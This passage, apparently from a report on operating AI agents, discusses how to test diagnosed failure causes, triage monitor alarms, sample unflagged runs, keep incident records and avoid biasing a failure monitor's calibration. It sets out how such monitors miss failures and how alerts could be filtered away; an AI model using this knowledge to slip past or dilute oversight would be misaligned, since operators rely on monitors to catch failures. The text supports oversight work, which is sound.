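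The original explanation could also still be right if the problem doesn't recur, because the agent may have made exactly that mistake once. Even if the problem does recur, the supposed trigger may not matter. The agent might leave files unsaved in every kind of task, not only after a calculation. To find out, the operator would need comparison tasks without the trigger.

Two human annotators checked the descriptions that ProbeAgent gives to groups of similar failures. Each annotator saw 30 failures, paired once with the assigned description and once with a description of a similar error. They accepted the assigned description in 90% of cases and rejected the alternative in 83%. These results support the accuracy of the descriptions, but they do not test whether the stated causes produced the failures. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the explanations, built the tasks and judged the results,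 so a mistake at one stage could carry over to the next.

This takes the most time and compute of the three ways to test a cause. ProbeAgent allows up to five rounds or 30 minutes to build each task and plans three sibling tasks for a new kind of failure. In a separate set of reruns, the agents averaged between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens per attempt, depending on the model and the software around it. At that rate, three attempts at each of three tasks would take between 1 million and 31 million input tokens, not counting those used by the model that builds and reviews the tasks. An operator would probably reserve this test for failures that are severe or already seem to repeat.

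### Human review

People still have to decide the cases that these checks leave open, so the number of useful alarms is limited by how much time they have. If a reviewer needs five minutes per run, the 610 alarms in the earlier example would take about 51 hours. Filtering them with the measured judge would leave 91, which would take under eight hours, but would also discard 54 real failures that the detector had found. Naagarajan and Streif recommend setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. At a 10% false-alarm rate, their best combination of signals would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% if 1% failed.

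Reviewers who see only flagged runs cannot tell how many failures the monitor misses. In the example, 80 of the 9,390 unflagged runs are failures. A random sample of 200 unflagged runs would contain fewer than two of these on average, so sampling alone is a slow way to find failures. Customer complaints and checks of the final state can find more, and a small random sample can then show whether those sources miss particular kinds of failure.

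It also helps if reviewers read the proposed cause only after deciding whether the run failed. A fluent explanation may convince them that a successful run failed, especially when the diagnostic stage always gives a cause. To check the diagnosis, they should see the original tool results and stored values as well as the model's summary.

Naagarajan and Streif warn that an organisation could use a cheap monitor to find its failed runs and discard them instead of reporting them. They recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail, so that anyone who removes or filters them leaves evidence.

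### Incident records that lead to corrections

Engineers in other industries use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS, to make sure someone acts on each failure and confirms the repair worked. Pan and colleagues propose using it for AI systems. Their paper adapts established methods and does not test the approach on deployed agents.

For the €150 order, a useful record would contain the log, the versions of the model and tools, the evidence that the order was wrong and the results of any replay. It would also name the repair, such as a new check on prices, and the test that the repaired agent passed. Confirmed diagnoses should be recorded separately from suspected ones, so that readers don't later mistake a language model's untested suggestion for an established fact.

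Records also need to include how often the agent ran. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely include this, so they give counts but not rates. If the shop recorded 12 misread prices in 10,000 runs one month and 15 in 20,000 runs the next, the number of incidents rose but the rate fell from 1.2 to 0.75 per thousand. The operator should also judge a repair by comparing the failure rates before and after it.

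A broad category such as "incomplete" can hide what an engineer needs to repair. When Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into eight fixed categories, 264 fell into the category for incomplete work. Their own method divided those 264 among 163 groups, distinguishing, for example, planning an action without carrying it out from doing research without producing the required file. These distinctions give an engineer more to work with, but so many small groups would be hard to manage.

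Pan and colleagues treat a change to a model, a policy or a permission as a repair and recommend retesting whatever the change affects. Evidence from the old version may no longer apply. After the shop adds its price check, it should replay the orders that failed, run a sample of orders that used to succeed, and collect new healthy runs for the monitor if the agent's normal behaviour has changed.

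Adding every false alarm to the monitor's calibration set would bias it, because those runs were selected for their high scores, even though reviewers confirmed they were healthy. Suppose 200 calibration runs include ten that score above the threshold, and the operator adds 50 false alarms. Now 60 of 250 runs score above it, so the threshold has to rise until only about 12 do, or 5%. The actual false-alarm rate would fall to around 1%, and the monitor would miss more failures. The operator can avoid this by adding random samples of healthy runs instead.

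Failures with confirmed causes can also serve as examples of faults, which healthy runs don't contain, but the records include only the failures that someone noticed. If the monitor catches most loops but few misread prices, loops will seem to be a larger share of failures than they are. The shop can reduce this bias by recording how it found each failure, and by checking the results of a random sample of runs against the stored orders to estimate how common each cause is.
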